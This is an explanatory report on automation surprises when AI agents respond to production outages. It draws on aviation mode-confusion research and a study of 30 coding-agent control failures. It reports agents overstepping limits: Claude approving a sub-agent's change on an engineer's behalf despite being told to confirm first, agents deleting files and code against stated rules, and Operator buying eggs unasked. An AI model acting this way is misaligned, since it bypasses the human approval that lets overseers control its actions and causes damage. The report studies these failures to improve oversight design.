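# Automation surprises when AI agents respond to live outages

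## Outages, the people who respond to them and the agents that now help

Companies that run large online services keep engineers on call day and night to deal with failures. Over the past two years, many of these companies have also begun using AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read logs and graphs, look for the cause of a failure and, in some set-ups, change the live system to fix it. An automation surprise occurs when an agent does something the engineers working with it did not expect, or fails to do something they were counting on. Aviation researchers used the term in the 1990s to describe airline crews being surprised by their autopilots, and the older research on the problem is mostly about cockpits and hospitals.

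### From alert to recovery

Suppose that at nine in the evening an online shop releases a new version of its checkout software to production, the live system that customers use. By twenty past nine, one payment in ten is failing. This exceeds a limit that the engineers set in advance, so a monitoring program sends an alert. The alert pages the engineer on call that week, who has agreed to answer within minutes at any hour.

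The engineer starts with triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Many alerts are noise, and the volume can be very high. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports a claim by the vendor NeuBird AI that some of its customers were getting millions of alerts a day, and that one ran a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents.

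This alert is real. The engineer declares an incident, the usual word for an outage or degradation that needs an urgent response, and brings in colleagues from the payments and database teams. Everyone working on the problem is a responder. One of them becomes incident commander and coordinates the others, deciding who checks what, which repair to try first and what to tell the rest of the company. The commander doesn't have to touch the system. Large companies write these roles down. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, describes Google's version as a well-established process with clear responsibilities and its own tools.

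A responder notices that the failures began soon after the nine o'clock release. Nobody knows yet what is wrong with the new code, but the commander decides to restore the old version (a rollback), and by ten the payments are going through. The rollback is a mitigation, an action that reduces the harm to users whether or not anyone has found the cause. The team can fix the bug in the morning. Other faults have their own standard mitigations. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests raising a concurrency limit when a surge of traffic overwhelms a function, and adding write capacity when a database reaches its limit.

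Teams judge themselves partly by their time to mitigate, which runs from the start or detection of an incident until the harm ends. The responders in this example spent most of the forty minutes gathering information, which is the obvious task to give an agent.

### How a response agent works

*AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, is about the company's site reliability engineers (SREs), the specialists who keep its services running. It gives an unusually full description of AI Operator, an agent that Google designed to be the first responder to production alerts.

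If AI Operator had been on duty at the shop, it would have started from the alert and run several investigations in parallel. One might read the error logs while another inspects the running jobs and a third checks the services that checkout depends on. The model forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them, guided by examples of how human experts investigated similar incidents. It also uses any anomalies that conventional monitoring tools have flagged in the service, any playbooks (written instructions for known faults) and any descriptions of how to carry out particular repairs. For complicated cases, it can start sub-agents that each investigate one part of the problem further. The designers keep the text that the model handles at each step as short as they can, because the record of a long incident can grow until the model loses track of the investigation or starts making things up.

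Once AI Operator has identified a cause, it selects a mitigation. It cannot run commands on production itself, so it has to send the change through a separate safety gateway. Then it waits for a fixed period. The wait matters because measurements lag behind repairs. Datadog's *Bits Remediation*, the documentation for a rival agent, warns that a check straight after a repair may still show the problem as unresolved, because errors from before the repair remain in the measuring window.

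If the alert has cleared, the loop ends. If the incident continues, AI Operator investigates again, taking the failed repair into account, and works out a new mitigation. If it cannot find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe operating boundaries, it escalates to a human and posts its whole investigation history in Google's incident tool, so that the engineer does not have to start from nothing. The agent therefore judges success by the alert, which is reasonable but imperfect, because an alert on the number of failed payments would also clear if customers stopped trying to pay.

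As it works, the agent shows its reasoning on a central screen, and the engineer on call can comment on any step or redirect it. Other agents may also be involved in the incident. Malesevic and Heiser list some at Google that summarise the chat channels, write handover documents when one engineer relieves another, draft the report afterwards and manage communications with people inside and outside the company.

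### Autonomy levels

Google grades its agents by which steps of an outage response they may take without a person. An agent "actuates" when it carries out a change in production, and "self-directs" when it handles an incident over several steps, changing the plan as results come in.

| Level | What the automation does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors the service | Everything after the alert |
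| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Approve every change and make it themselves |
| L2, partial | Also actuates changes | Approve each change first, and direct longer responses |
| L3, high | Also approves its own changes in well-defined scenarios | Direct responses that take several steps |
| L4, full | Also self-directs | No required step |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues put approval under "Mitigate" in their table, but their meaning is clear from the text. They also describe L0 inconsistently, with monitoring automated in the table but everything left to humans in the text. This inconsistency matters little, since any service that sends alerts has some automatic monitoring.

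The most important step is from L2 to L3. At L2, the agent prepares the rollback and a person must approve it. At L3, the agent rolls back on its own in specific, well-defined scenarios, and people often get a notification. Google requires much stronger evidence of reliability for L3 because nobody reviews the change before it reaches users.

AI Operator runs at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The first category depends on the operation and the second on the severity of the outage, so a critical operation during a minor incident would seem to fall under both. The safety gateway can change an L3 request to L2 when the risk looks high. This is prudent, but it means an engineer cannot always tell from the incident alone whether the agent will ask before acting. The retry step also comes close to L4, whose definition includes trying another mitigation when the first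 one fails. Presumably AI Operator stays at L3 because it retries only within familiar kinds of incident, though the white paper does not explicitly define the boundary.

### How widely companies use them

By late 2026, agents that investigate incidents are common. Agents that repair production without asking are less common, although several vendors now offer them. Most of the numbers come from companies that sell the agents, but the analyst firm Futurum surveyed 839 organisations in the second half of 2026. Its *Is PagerDuty’s New Operations Cloud the Key to Autonomous Incident Management?* reports that 57% had deployed automated root-cause analysis in their monitoring and incident work. That category includes more than language-model agents and covers diagnosis but not repair, so the share of organisations with an agent like AI Operator is probably much lower.

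Microsoft publishes the largest figures. When it put its Azure SRE Agent on general sale in March 2026, it counted more than 1,300 agents at work on its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), published in August, reports use by over 3,000 internal services and more than 1.5 million incidents processed, "up to 50%" of them resolved without human intervention. That would be as many as 750,000 resolved incidents, over twenty times the March figure. Some of the increase must be growth, but the two announcements probably count different things, and the August one does not define an incident or a resolution. Customers can choose between a review mode, in which a person approves each action, and an autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends automation for repeatable jobs such as restarting an unhealthy service or rolling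 back a failed deployment.

AWS is more cautious about repairs. Its agent, AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), became generally available in March 2026. AWS names Capital One, United Airlines and T-Mobile as users, though T-Mobile says it is still piloting the product. Much of the agent's work is investigation. When a partner of the restaurant-software company Zenchef had trouble with an integration, Zenchef's engineers were busy with a hackathon and their monitoring showed nothing useful. In 20 to 30 minutes, the agent ruled out authentication, checked recent deployments and found a new software version that could not handle an unfamiliar value in the database. The agent could not create or modify resources on request until 25 August 2026, according to AWS's change log, *What's new*, and customers have to switch this ability on. Even then, nothing runs until a person approves it, which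 would be L2 on Google's scale. AWS also shows customers how to attach a second agent that takes the first one's findings, edits the code and submits the fix for review. That review is the only manual step between the alarm and the deployed fix.

Datadog, a monitoring company, lets an engineer copy the agent's suggested command and run it, click a button to have the agent run it, or let the agent act alone where an administrator has allowed that kind of action. The third option is still in preview. Datadog says that thousands of organisations have used its investigating agent in production, but TechTarget's *DASH 2026* pointed out in June that nobody outside Datadog had data on the quality of its fixes.

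PagerDuty, whose software does the paging at many companies, announced in March 2026 that customers could put its agent on their on-call schedules, where it triages and diagnoses an incident before anyone is paged (maria_yarotska, 2026, *Introducing PagerDuty Spring 26 Release*). At the time, the company planned early access to a "fully autonomous responder" for the second half of the year. On 4 November it launched a new agent, Paige, which Kelly (2026), in *‘This is a massive change’*, calls a digital assistant for teams responding to incidents. Lagonsin (2026), in *PagerDuty launches Paige AI agent & PD Labs in ANZ*, reports early access for customers in Australia and New Zealand.

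Newer products take over more of the human responders' work. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, put an on-call version on general sale in October. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, say that it handles thousands of production alerts a day, and that at one customer it often fixes medium-severity problems, or prepares and tests a fix, before paging an engineer. In December NeuBird introduced a product in which, according to Stevens, the agent acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment.

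### What an automation surprise is

Airliners went through a similar change decades ago. Autopilots took over nearly every function of a normal flight, and errors from fatigue fell, but new problems appeared in how pilots and autopilots interacted. A chapter in *Advances in Aviation Psychology* (Taylor & Francis, 2017) lists several names for these problems, including "mode confusion" and "automation surprise", and cites work on automation surprise from as early as 1980.

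The definition of an automation surprise that has remained in use comes from *Automation surprises*, a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). Woods and Sarter (1998) restate it in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA. In an automation surprise, something the automation does or does not do surprises the crew because they are mistaken about what it is set up to do, what it is doing now or what it will do next.

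All of these have counterparts at the online shop. The engineer may believe the agent will ask before a rollback when its settings allow it to proceed without asking. The engineer may think the agent is still reading logs when it has already begun moving traffic to another data centre, or expect it to stop after one failed repair when it is about to try a second.

The gap usually opens some time before the surprise. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed their mistake from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the cockpit displays. The aircraft might, for example, fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there might be little time to recover. Pilots describing such incidents asked things like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The evidence came from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. Studies of doctors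 using computer-based systems in critical care showed the same pattern.

According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. An agent at L3 meets the first condition by definition. The second seems likely too, since Malesevic and Heiser concede that today's AI-based systems are "not always deterministic". An engineer who has watched the agent handle ten outages therefore knows less about how it will handle the eleventh than a pilot would know about what an autopilot will do. Google tries to address the third by displaying the agent's reasoning. The cockpit studies are a good guide to where trouble might arise in an outage, but not to how often, because they are nearly thirty years old and concern machines with a fixed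 list of modes.

Resilience engineering, the study of how people and systems cope with the unexpected, took up the problem largely because most of these surprises did not end in accidents. Woods and Sarter found that pilots and training departments had worked around the awkward parts of the automation with policies, recipes and private tricks, including advice on when to switch it off. Human skill was making up for weak design, so a count of accidents would have made the design look better than it was. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) connects this with a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that the human operator's contribution becomes more crucial as a control system becomes more advanced. On this view, variation in how people work is an asset, and few of the usual safety measures would succeed without it.

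Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong in a surprise. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, distinguishes an account based on the individual's thinking from one in which people and machines make sense of a situation jointly. On the first account, the engineer had a wrong picture of the agent, and better training or a better display should correct it. On the second, the whole group, including the agent, has to understand the outage. An engineer who knows the agent well can still misjudge it if a colleague redirected it ten minutes earlier and told nobody.

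## Mode confusion, or not knowing what the agent is set to do

A mode is a state in which a machine behaves in a particular way. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gives the example of a phone, which reacts differently to the same inputs when "do not disturb" is on. Google's autonomy levels are also modes, since an agent that makes a repair without asking at L3 waits for approval at L2. To predict what the agent will do, a responder has to know which mode it is in, what it does in that mode and what would make it switch modes. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in, and so about what it will do.

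Even a simple machine can cause mode confusion. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow highway traffic one rainy night. When the rain stopped, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down for the bend at the end of the ramp. When its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control started accelerating the car, which sped into the intersection. The intersection was luckily empty.

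The car had no display for the cruise control, and its switches sat in the same position whether the system was just on or was ready to take over again at 40. Andre and Degani point out that a driver who understood cruise control perfectly but didn't remember the last button press could not have predicted what the car would do. Companies often respond to automation surprises with more training, which would not have helped here.

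That car had one transition that happened without a command. Airliners have many more, and the displays that show them are scattered around the cockpit.

### What pilots missed

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) collects three studies of pilots using the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route from targets the pilots type in. The system has at least five ways to change altitude. It changes mode when a pilot tells it to, but also on its own when the aircraft reaches a target or when the pilot's settings would make the aircraft unsafe.

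The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and got 135 replies. About two thirds of these pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. These percentages are weak evidence about pilots in general, because only 15% replied and pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to do so. The incidents the respondents described are more useful. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Typically, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that pushed the airspeed out of range, and the system had switched modes to protect the aircraft, sometimes changing the rate dramatically.

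Sarter then watched ten crews learn to fly the same aircraft over fifteen simulator sessions. They picked up the standard procedures quickly, but in the later sessions they still had trouble tracking mode changes they hadn't commanded. A pilot who could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal takeoff might be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

In the third study, twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems identified in the earlier studies and questioned the pilots as they flew.

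- Asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttles, which at that speed would push the power back up. One of the four who did mention it thought it was just standard procedure.
- Five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, becomes available.
- Three could name all three ways of getting out of the automatic approach mode. Seven knew none.
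- When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the final descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display from which the indications had vanished.

The pilots were asked about the aborted takeoff but did not fly it, so their answers showed what they knew, not what they would have done with the throttles moving under their hands. When pressed, two said they would hold the throttles back just in case, which might have worked. Still, the gaps in knowledge were large even though most of the pilots were experienced, and some had not known the gaps existed. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Surveys that ask people how well they understand their automation will therefore tend to understate the problem, and this presumably includes surveys of engineers.

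Seven pilots, five of them trainees, typed a new target into the computer but forgot to switch on a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the system like a colleague, who would have understood that they wanted the aircraft to reach the new target. People are much more likely to make this assumption about an agent that converses in fluent English than about a 1990s computer with a keypad.

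Mode confusion contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Selecting a lower altitude inside that band put the autopilot into open descent, a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits already in the computer. The crew had not asked for open descent, so they had little reason to check the display for it, and they found out ten seconds before impact.

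### Searching for surprises automatically

All of this evidence came from automation already in service. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposes finding the same problems by comparing two descriptions, one of the machine and one of the operator's mental model, which is the simplified picture the operator uses to predict what the machine will do. Each description is a state machine, which lists the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A program tries every possible sequence of events on both and reports any sequence after which they disagree. Engineers had long used this technique, called model checking, on computer chips and communication protocols.

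Rushby's example comes from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews, some of them flying the MD-88. One crew, level at 2,100 feet, received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 as the target, which armed altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off at the target. Without it, the aircraft keeps climbing. Soon after passing 4,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off and disarmed capture because it was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to change the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off and put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with no altitude limit. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as they went through the target. They levelled off at about 5,500.

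The captain was wrong about this, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign was a small cockpit window that had changed from "ALT" to blank.

To put this in Rushby's terms, the machine needs two variables. One is the climb mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude) and the other is whether capture is armed. The pilot's model needs just one, a yes or no to the question of whether the aircraft will stop at the target. A reasonable pilot would think that the answer becomes yes on arming capture and stays yes until the aircraft arrives, unless the pilot disarms it. The two descriptions agree as long as this condition holds:

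*pilot expects a level-off* = *capture is armed* OR *climb mode is levelling off*

Rushby's program started from an arbitrary state and found a violation in three steps.

| Event | Climb mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a level-off | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
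| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | **No** |

This is the captain's mistake. The search took about a quarter of a second on a 1990s computer. The trouble starts one step before the pilot's expectations and the machine's behavior diverge. In the third state they still match, but the machine has changed in a way that makes the pilot's next routine action dangerous.

The problem was harder to fix than to find. Two other researchers had suggested leaving capture armed until the aircraft reached its target. Rushby added this change to the model, and the search found a new surprise, in which selecting altitude hold silently disarmed capture. He fixed that and found another, in which a pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during the levelling-off manoeuvre would think they had cancelled it, although the aircraft was still levelling off. He then made the machine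 ignore the button during the manoeuvre, and the program checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, and disagreements appeared everywhere. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, a kind of indicator Degani's car lacked, and had the pilot read it before doing anything. After that, none of the pilot's actions produced a surprise.

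Rushby invented the mental model, though it is plausible, and he says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot. The method can reveal surprises but cannot prove that none remain, and it does not account for an operator who is overloaded or looking elsewhere. It covers more than simulator trials do, because the program tries every sequence the model allows, while test pilots can fly only so many missions.

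### The same exercise for a response agent

For a response agent, the machine's state would include the autonomy level, any change running or waiting, and who has approved it. The responder's model can be simpler and might include only whether a change is under way and whether the agent will ask before making the next one. In each row below, the responder starts with correct beliefs.

| Sequence of events | Responder's model | Actual state | What the responder does next |
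|---|---|---|---|
| An agent at L3 sends a rollback to the safety gateway. The gateway rates it as risky and lowers the agent to L2. | The rollback is running | Nothing is running, and the agent is waiting for approval | Waits for the errors to fall |
| The responder tells the agent to confirm every change. The main agent gives the work to a sub-agent, then approves the sub-agent's change on the responder's behalf. | Nothing will change until I approve it | The change has gone ahead | Carries on reading logs |
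| The responder stops the agent while it is moving traffic, then asks it a question. The new message restarts the move. | The move has stopped | The move is running again | Starts a different repair |

The first row is hypothetical, but it could happen with just a gateway like Google's and a responder who misses the notification. The responder takes no action. Sarter and Woods note that the early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, where the user had to act before anything bad could happen. When a machine changes modes by itself, waiting can be the error. In an outage, responders lose however many minutes pass before somebody asks why the errors aren't falling.

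The case in the second row really happened, though in everyday coding rather than during an outage. In his conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, describes an engineer who asked Claude to add a translation for a piece of text and to confirm before changing the wording. Claude passed the job to a translation sub-agent. When it finished, Claude answered in the engineer's place, declared the work perfect and told the sub-agent to commit it. The change caused an incident. Reed collected his stories from other incident specialists and gives few details, so it is unclear how bad the incident was or whether any software setting would have enforced the confirmation. He remarks that when a team of people agrees that nobody should touch a button, a member rarely tells someone else that they can.

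Rushby's search could have caught this if applied to the software around the language model. The model is too unpredictable to write down as a state machine, but the permissions, approvals and gateways around it are ordinary code. An analyst could describe that code and assume the model can do anything it permits. Rushby's description of the aircraft is deliberately loose in a similar way (the aircraft can approach its target several times in a row), because extra behaviours can add false alarms but cannot hide a real disagreement. The second row would then appear within a few steps, because if the code lets the main agent approve changes, a written request to confirm with the responder doesn't rule out any behaviour.

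This would cause many false alarms, because these agents can do so much. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, compares their surprise when it wrote files or sent emails without warning to the surprises in the cockpit studies. It adds that such an agent's range of actions is broader and harder to anticipate than a cockpit system's. Users may not even know that the agent has different modes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a person who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and thought it was only searching, but it bought a dozen without being asked.

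More people also work on an outage than in a cockpit. Sarter and Woods warn that a system's mode becomes harder to track when several people can change it without each other's consent. In a busy incident channel, anyone who can send the agent a message could change its mode.

### Thirty control failures in coding agents

The third row of the table adapts a case from *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026). OpenAI's Codex stalled while condensing its conversation history. The user stopped that step, but the next message started it again. The paper is the closest thing to a modern counterpart of the pilots' incident reports. It reconstructs 30 such episodes from public complaints about three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (14 episodes), Codex (12) and Google's Gemini CLI (4).

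Users filed the complaints as GitHub issues between January 2025 and 8 September 2026. A first search returned 137 candidates. Yan read 16 in full and kept 13, which yielded 15 episodes because three people had reported problems in one thread. A broader search returned 1,161 candidates, including the original 16. A script ranked these by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation about control and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new ones, mostly as extracts at first, and kept 15 more. To qualify, a report had to describe a goal, an expectation about control, and a consequential action or change in the agent's control state. It also had to show either an apparent breach of the expected boundary or a failed attempt to stop the agent or recover.

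Yan's central idea is the "perceived control contract", the boundary that a person relies on when letting an agent proceed without asking again. It serves the same purpose as the mental model in Rushby's method, but Yan derived it from what real users wrote. People infer this boundary from signals that differ widely in reliability. Code enforces a sandbox rule, a model may or may not follow a written instruction, and an agent's past behaviour guarantees nothing. In 12 episodes, the person relied on documented or visible product behaviour, in five on a control they had configured, in five on an instruction they had written, and in one on the agent's past behaviour. In the other seven, the person stated an expectation without explaining its basis.

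Yan then compared each contract with what the software actually enforced, and found four kinds of gap:

- Unclear enforcement (17 episodes). The control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. They loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, and the agent was editing files with shell commands instead. It corrupted a file, and the damage had spread to the backups by the time the user noticed days later.
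- Unseen capability (5). The person did not know that the tool could do something at all. A background feature woke one user's display 42 times in a night.
- A soft instruction treated as hard (5). A Gemini CLI user asked the agent to delete only old notes and to show a list first. It deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. The instruction had no punctuation and another user thought it ambiguous, so this was not plain disobedience.
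- A broken hard control (3). The person understood the control correctly and it failed. Another Gemini CLI user had 14 rules forbidding dangerous commands, all listed as active, and the agent deleted a branch of the code twice anyway.

If these proportions held more widely, making existing controls more reliable would fix few problems, and showing people what each control covers would address many more. But the line between the 17 and the 3 is debatable. The subfolder rules were a documented feature, so a user whose safety rules silently fail to load could fairly call that a broken control. Yan counts it as unclear enforcement because the loader worked as programmed.

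Nobody in the 30 episodes reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. The selection rule nearly guarantees the zero, because someone who spots a bad command and refuses it has no consequential action to report. The 16 is more informative, because the rule allowed reports from people who caught the agent midway, and there were only nine.

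Of the 22 attempts to intervene with a known outcome, six contained the problem fully, eight partially and eight not at all. Five people did not try, and the outcome is unknown for three more. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its edits without checking whether this would also destroy the user's unsaved work. Another person pressed "Continue" after a safety block, and the logs recorded 15 identical terminations.

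In three episodes users made the opposite mistake, as in the first row of the table, and thought the agent could do more than it could. Codex users had turned full access on and approval requests off, but the agent could not make deletions they had expressly authorised. A hidden policy for each task was overriding the visible setting, and users saw only an error message that policy had blocked the command. Because approval requests were off, they could not approve the command either.

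Seventeen episodes ended in material damage or worse, and in three of them the damage was critical or irreversible. In 18 of the 19 cases where the report described recovery, it took at least moderate work. Some users could not tell which record of their work was the real one. After an unexpected shutdown and two restarts, one user saw an old checkpoint with a button to continue, but didn't press it for fear of repeating steps that had already taken effect.

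These numbers describe the 30 incidents fairly well, but they can't be used to estimate how often anything happens, as Yan acknowledges. Other people had reproduced the fault in 14 cases, source code confirmed it in three, and a maintainer confirmed it in one. The other 12 depend on the user's account. Yan chose cases because they were informative, and the sample favours well-documented incidents. There is no record of why the first 16 looked promising. The 30 incidents come from only 24 distinct technical problems, and each new batch was still adding new problems when Yan stopped. One person did all the coding, with an AI assistant proposing candidate categories, and skipped a planned check in which the same person would have recoded a fifth of the cases.

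These agents were also doing development work rather than responding to outages, usually for one person who had some say in how the agent was set up. The mechanisms should carry over, because response agents also combine permission rules, written instructions and sub-agents, and some of them, such as Devin's on-call version, are coding agents used for on-call work. But the counts should not carry over, because the working conditions differ. Responders have monitoring and colleagues, so they would probably notice damage sooner than a developer who finds a corrupted file days later. On the other hand, an engineer on call often works with permissions that an administrator chose months earlier, and may have only a vague expectation that the agent usually asks before acting. Yan hypothesizes that people with less insight into their agents than these developers would fare worse.

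## Clumsy automation, or help that adds work at the busiest moments

An agent can make an outage harder to handle even when the responder knows exactly what it is set to do. Using an agent takes attention, which is scarcest in the first minutes of an outage. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, described the same problem in airliners in the 1980s. He called it clumsy automation, meaning automation that saves effort when work is light but adds effort when work is heavy. A slide from GSAW (2013), a workshop on satellite ground systems, quotes his complaint that some new computerised cockpits created bottlenecks "where pilots are least able to deal with them".

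*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload. Wiener's slides for a talk, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, list among the findings that workload could go up or down, and that pilots spent less time looking outside near an airport. Both findings are plausible, though they are mostly pilots' opinions and not measurements of workload. On a long cruise, the flight computer saves work when the crew has little to do anyway. But if a controller changes the runway ten minutes before landing, somebody has to look down and reprogram the computer while the crew is also slowing the aircraft, talking on the radio and watching for traffic.

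This is why the timing of work can matter more than the total amount. Having little to do over the ocean doesn't give the pilots more attention for the approach.

### A new monitor in the operating room

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied the introduction of a computer system that monitored patients during heart surgery. The system combined more of the monitoring in one machine than earlier systems had, automated more functions, and changed the displays and controls. Cook and Woods traced how physicians used it in 22 operations, most of which used a heart-lung bypass machine. The new system added mental and physical work, which tended to come when the staff were already busiest.

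Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, explain one way a display can add work at the busiest moments. Computers let designers put more and more data on a single screen, so users see only part of it at once and have to navigate to the rest. This is a small nuisance while a patient is stable, but a bigger one when the patient's blood pressure is falling and the number that would explain it is in another window.

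The staff adapted both the system's setup and their own way of working, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring and task tailoring. Fixing the screen in one layout before surgery would be system tailoring, and doing all the button-pressing in a quiet period would be task tailoring. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, a companion paper, argues that researchers should study these adaptations closely because they show how people actually process information and make decisions.

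The same should hold for outages. If engineers mute an agent until the service has recovered, or keep a file of prompts written during calmer periods, they have probably learned when the agent gets in the way. The study covered one product in one group of operating rooms thirty years ago, so it shows that the mechanism is real but provides little evidence of how common it is.

### What an agent removes and what it adds

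With an agent on the team during the online shop's outage, the responders' work would change roughly as follows.

| Stage | Work the agent removes | Work the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, 9:20 to 9:25 | Opening dashboards, looking up what the alert means | Prompting the agent, reading its first summary |
| Investigation, 9:25 to 9:45 | Collecting logs, searching recent changes, finding similar past incidents | Checking its claims against the data, correcting it, telling it what it cannot see |
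| Repair, 9:45 to 10:00 | Working out and typing the commands | Reading its plan, answering approval requests, checking what it changed |
| After recovery | Writing the timeline and a first draft of the report | Correcting the draft |

Engineers can easily share or postpone much of the work in the middle column. One can read logs while another checks recent releases, and the report can wait until morning. The work in the right-hand column is harder to share or postpone, because whoever directs the agent has to read its findings before using them, and an approval request holds up the repair until somebody answers it.

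Approval requests can also bunch together at a bad time. Google's safety gateway requires approval when the risk looks high or production is in an unusual state. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues rightly note, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be harmless on a normal day but dangerous when the region is at its busiest. But production is nearly always in an unusual state during a large outage, so an agent that hardly ever asks for approval in a normal week may send most of its requests then, when responders have the least time to read them. It's probably still right to ask, but designers should plan for the requests to come in clusters.

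Google times another request much better. To evaluate its agents, it needs engineers to label which repair ended each incident. The software waits until the engineer has declared the incident mitigated, then suggests a label for the engineer to accept, change or reject.

Checking the AI's output can take more work than any of the other added tasks. Reed describes an incident in which a service written in the programming language Go mishandled an unusual case that an older Java version handled correctly. The responders asked an AI to translate the relevant Java code into Go. They didn't know Go, which is why they used AI and also why they found the result hard to review. The new code had no unit tests, since nobody had asked for any, and it caused a second incident once deployed. The original incident lasted several days. Reed thinks the AI's code made it two to three times as long, but concedes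 that this is impossible to prove.

### Less work in total, but too much in the first ten minutes

This example uses invented numbers for the minutes of attention that an outage requires from the on-call engineer, who is alone for the first ten minutes while colleagues join. The engineer can give ten minutes of attention in each ten-minute period.

| Time since the alert | Attention needed without the agent | Attention needed with the agent |
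|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | 8 | **13** |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 9 | 5 |
| 20 to 30 minutes | 9 | 4 |
| 30 to 40 minutes | 8 | 5 |
| After recovery | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 64 | 39 |

The agent saves 25 minutes overall, or 39% of the work, but in the first row it raises the engineer's work from eight minutes to thirteen. Without the agent, the engineer spends three minutes confirming that the alert is real, three declaring the incident and calling colleagues, and two starting on the logs. The agent takes over the logs, which leaves six minutes, but it adds two minutes of prompting, two of reading, two of checking and one for an approval request.

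In general, an agent overloads the responder in any period where

*work added* − *work removed* > *spare attention*

In the first ten minutes, this is 7 − 2 = 5, while spare attention is 10 − 8 = 2. The condition does not include the total saving.

The three minutes of excess work carry over into the second period, which has five minutes to spare, so the engineer catches up before minute 20 and the outage may well end sooner than it would have without the agent. The risk is that the engineer delays or skips something important in the meantime. If the engineer puts off calling the database team, the experts arrive late, and if the engineer skips the checking, a wrong first guess by the agent goes unexamined just as everyone is forming a view of the problem.

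An engineer could ignore the agent for ten minutes, which works if the agent only investigates and sends no messages until someone wants them.

### An assistant that interrupts

Some AI assistants interrupt without being asked. In another of Reed's cases, someone in an incident's Slack channel asked two colleagues to confirm that they were both away from their keyboards and would be back by 7:40. An AI assistant then announced that it had searched the company's knowledge and privately shared a suggestion with one of the people there. The suggestion was that both colleagues were away and should be back soon.

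The company had bought a tool that reads all of its documents, tickets and chat, and the tool handled the incident channel like any other. Nobody had decided to put an agent on the incident. A product built for outages would presumably do better.

A useless message takes only a few seconds to read, but everyone in the channel has to read it to find out that it is useless. The vendor NeuBird surveyed 1,039 people who work in IT operations in February 2026 and found that 93% of organisations bring at least three engineers into a serious incident, and nearly 40% bring in six to ten, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). It also found that 83% of teams use four or more tools during the incident, so an assistant that posts its own messages gives them one more place to look.

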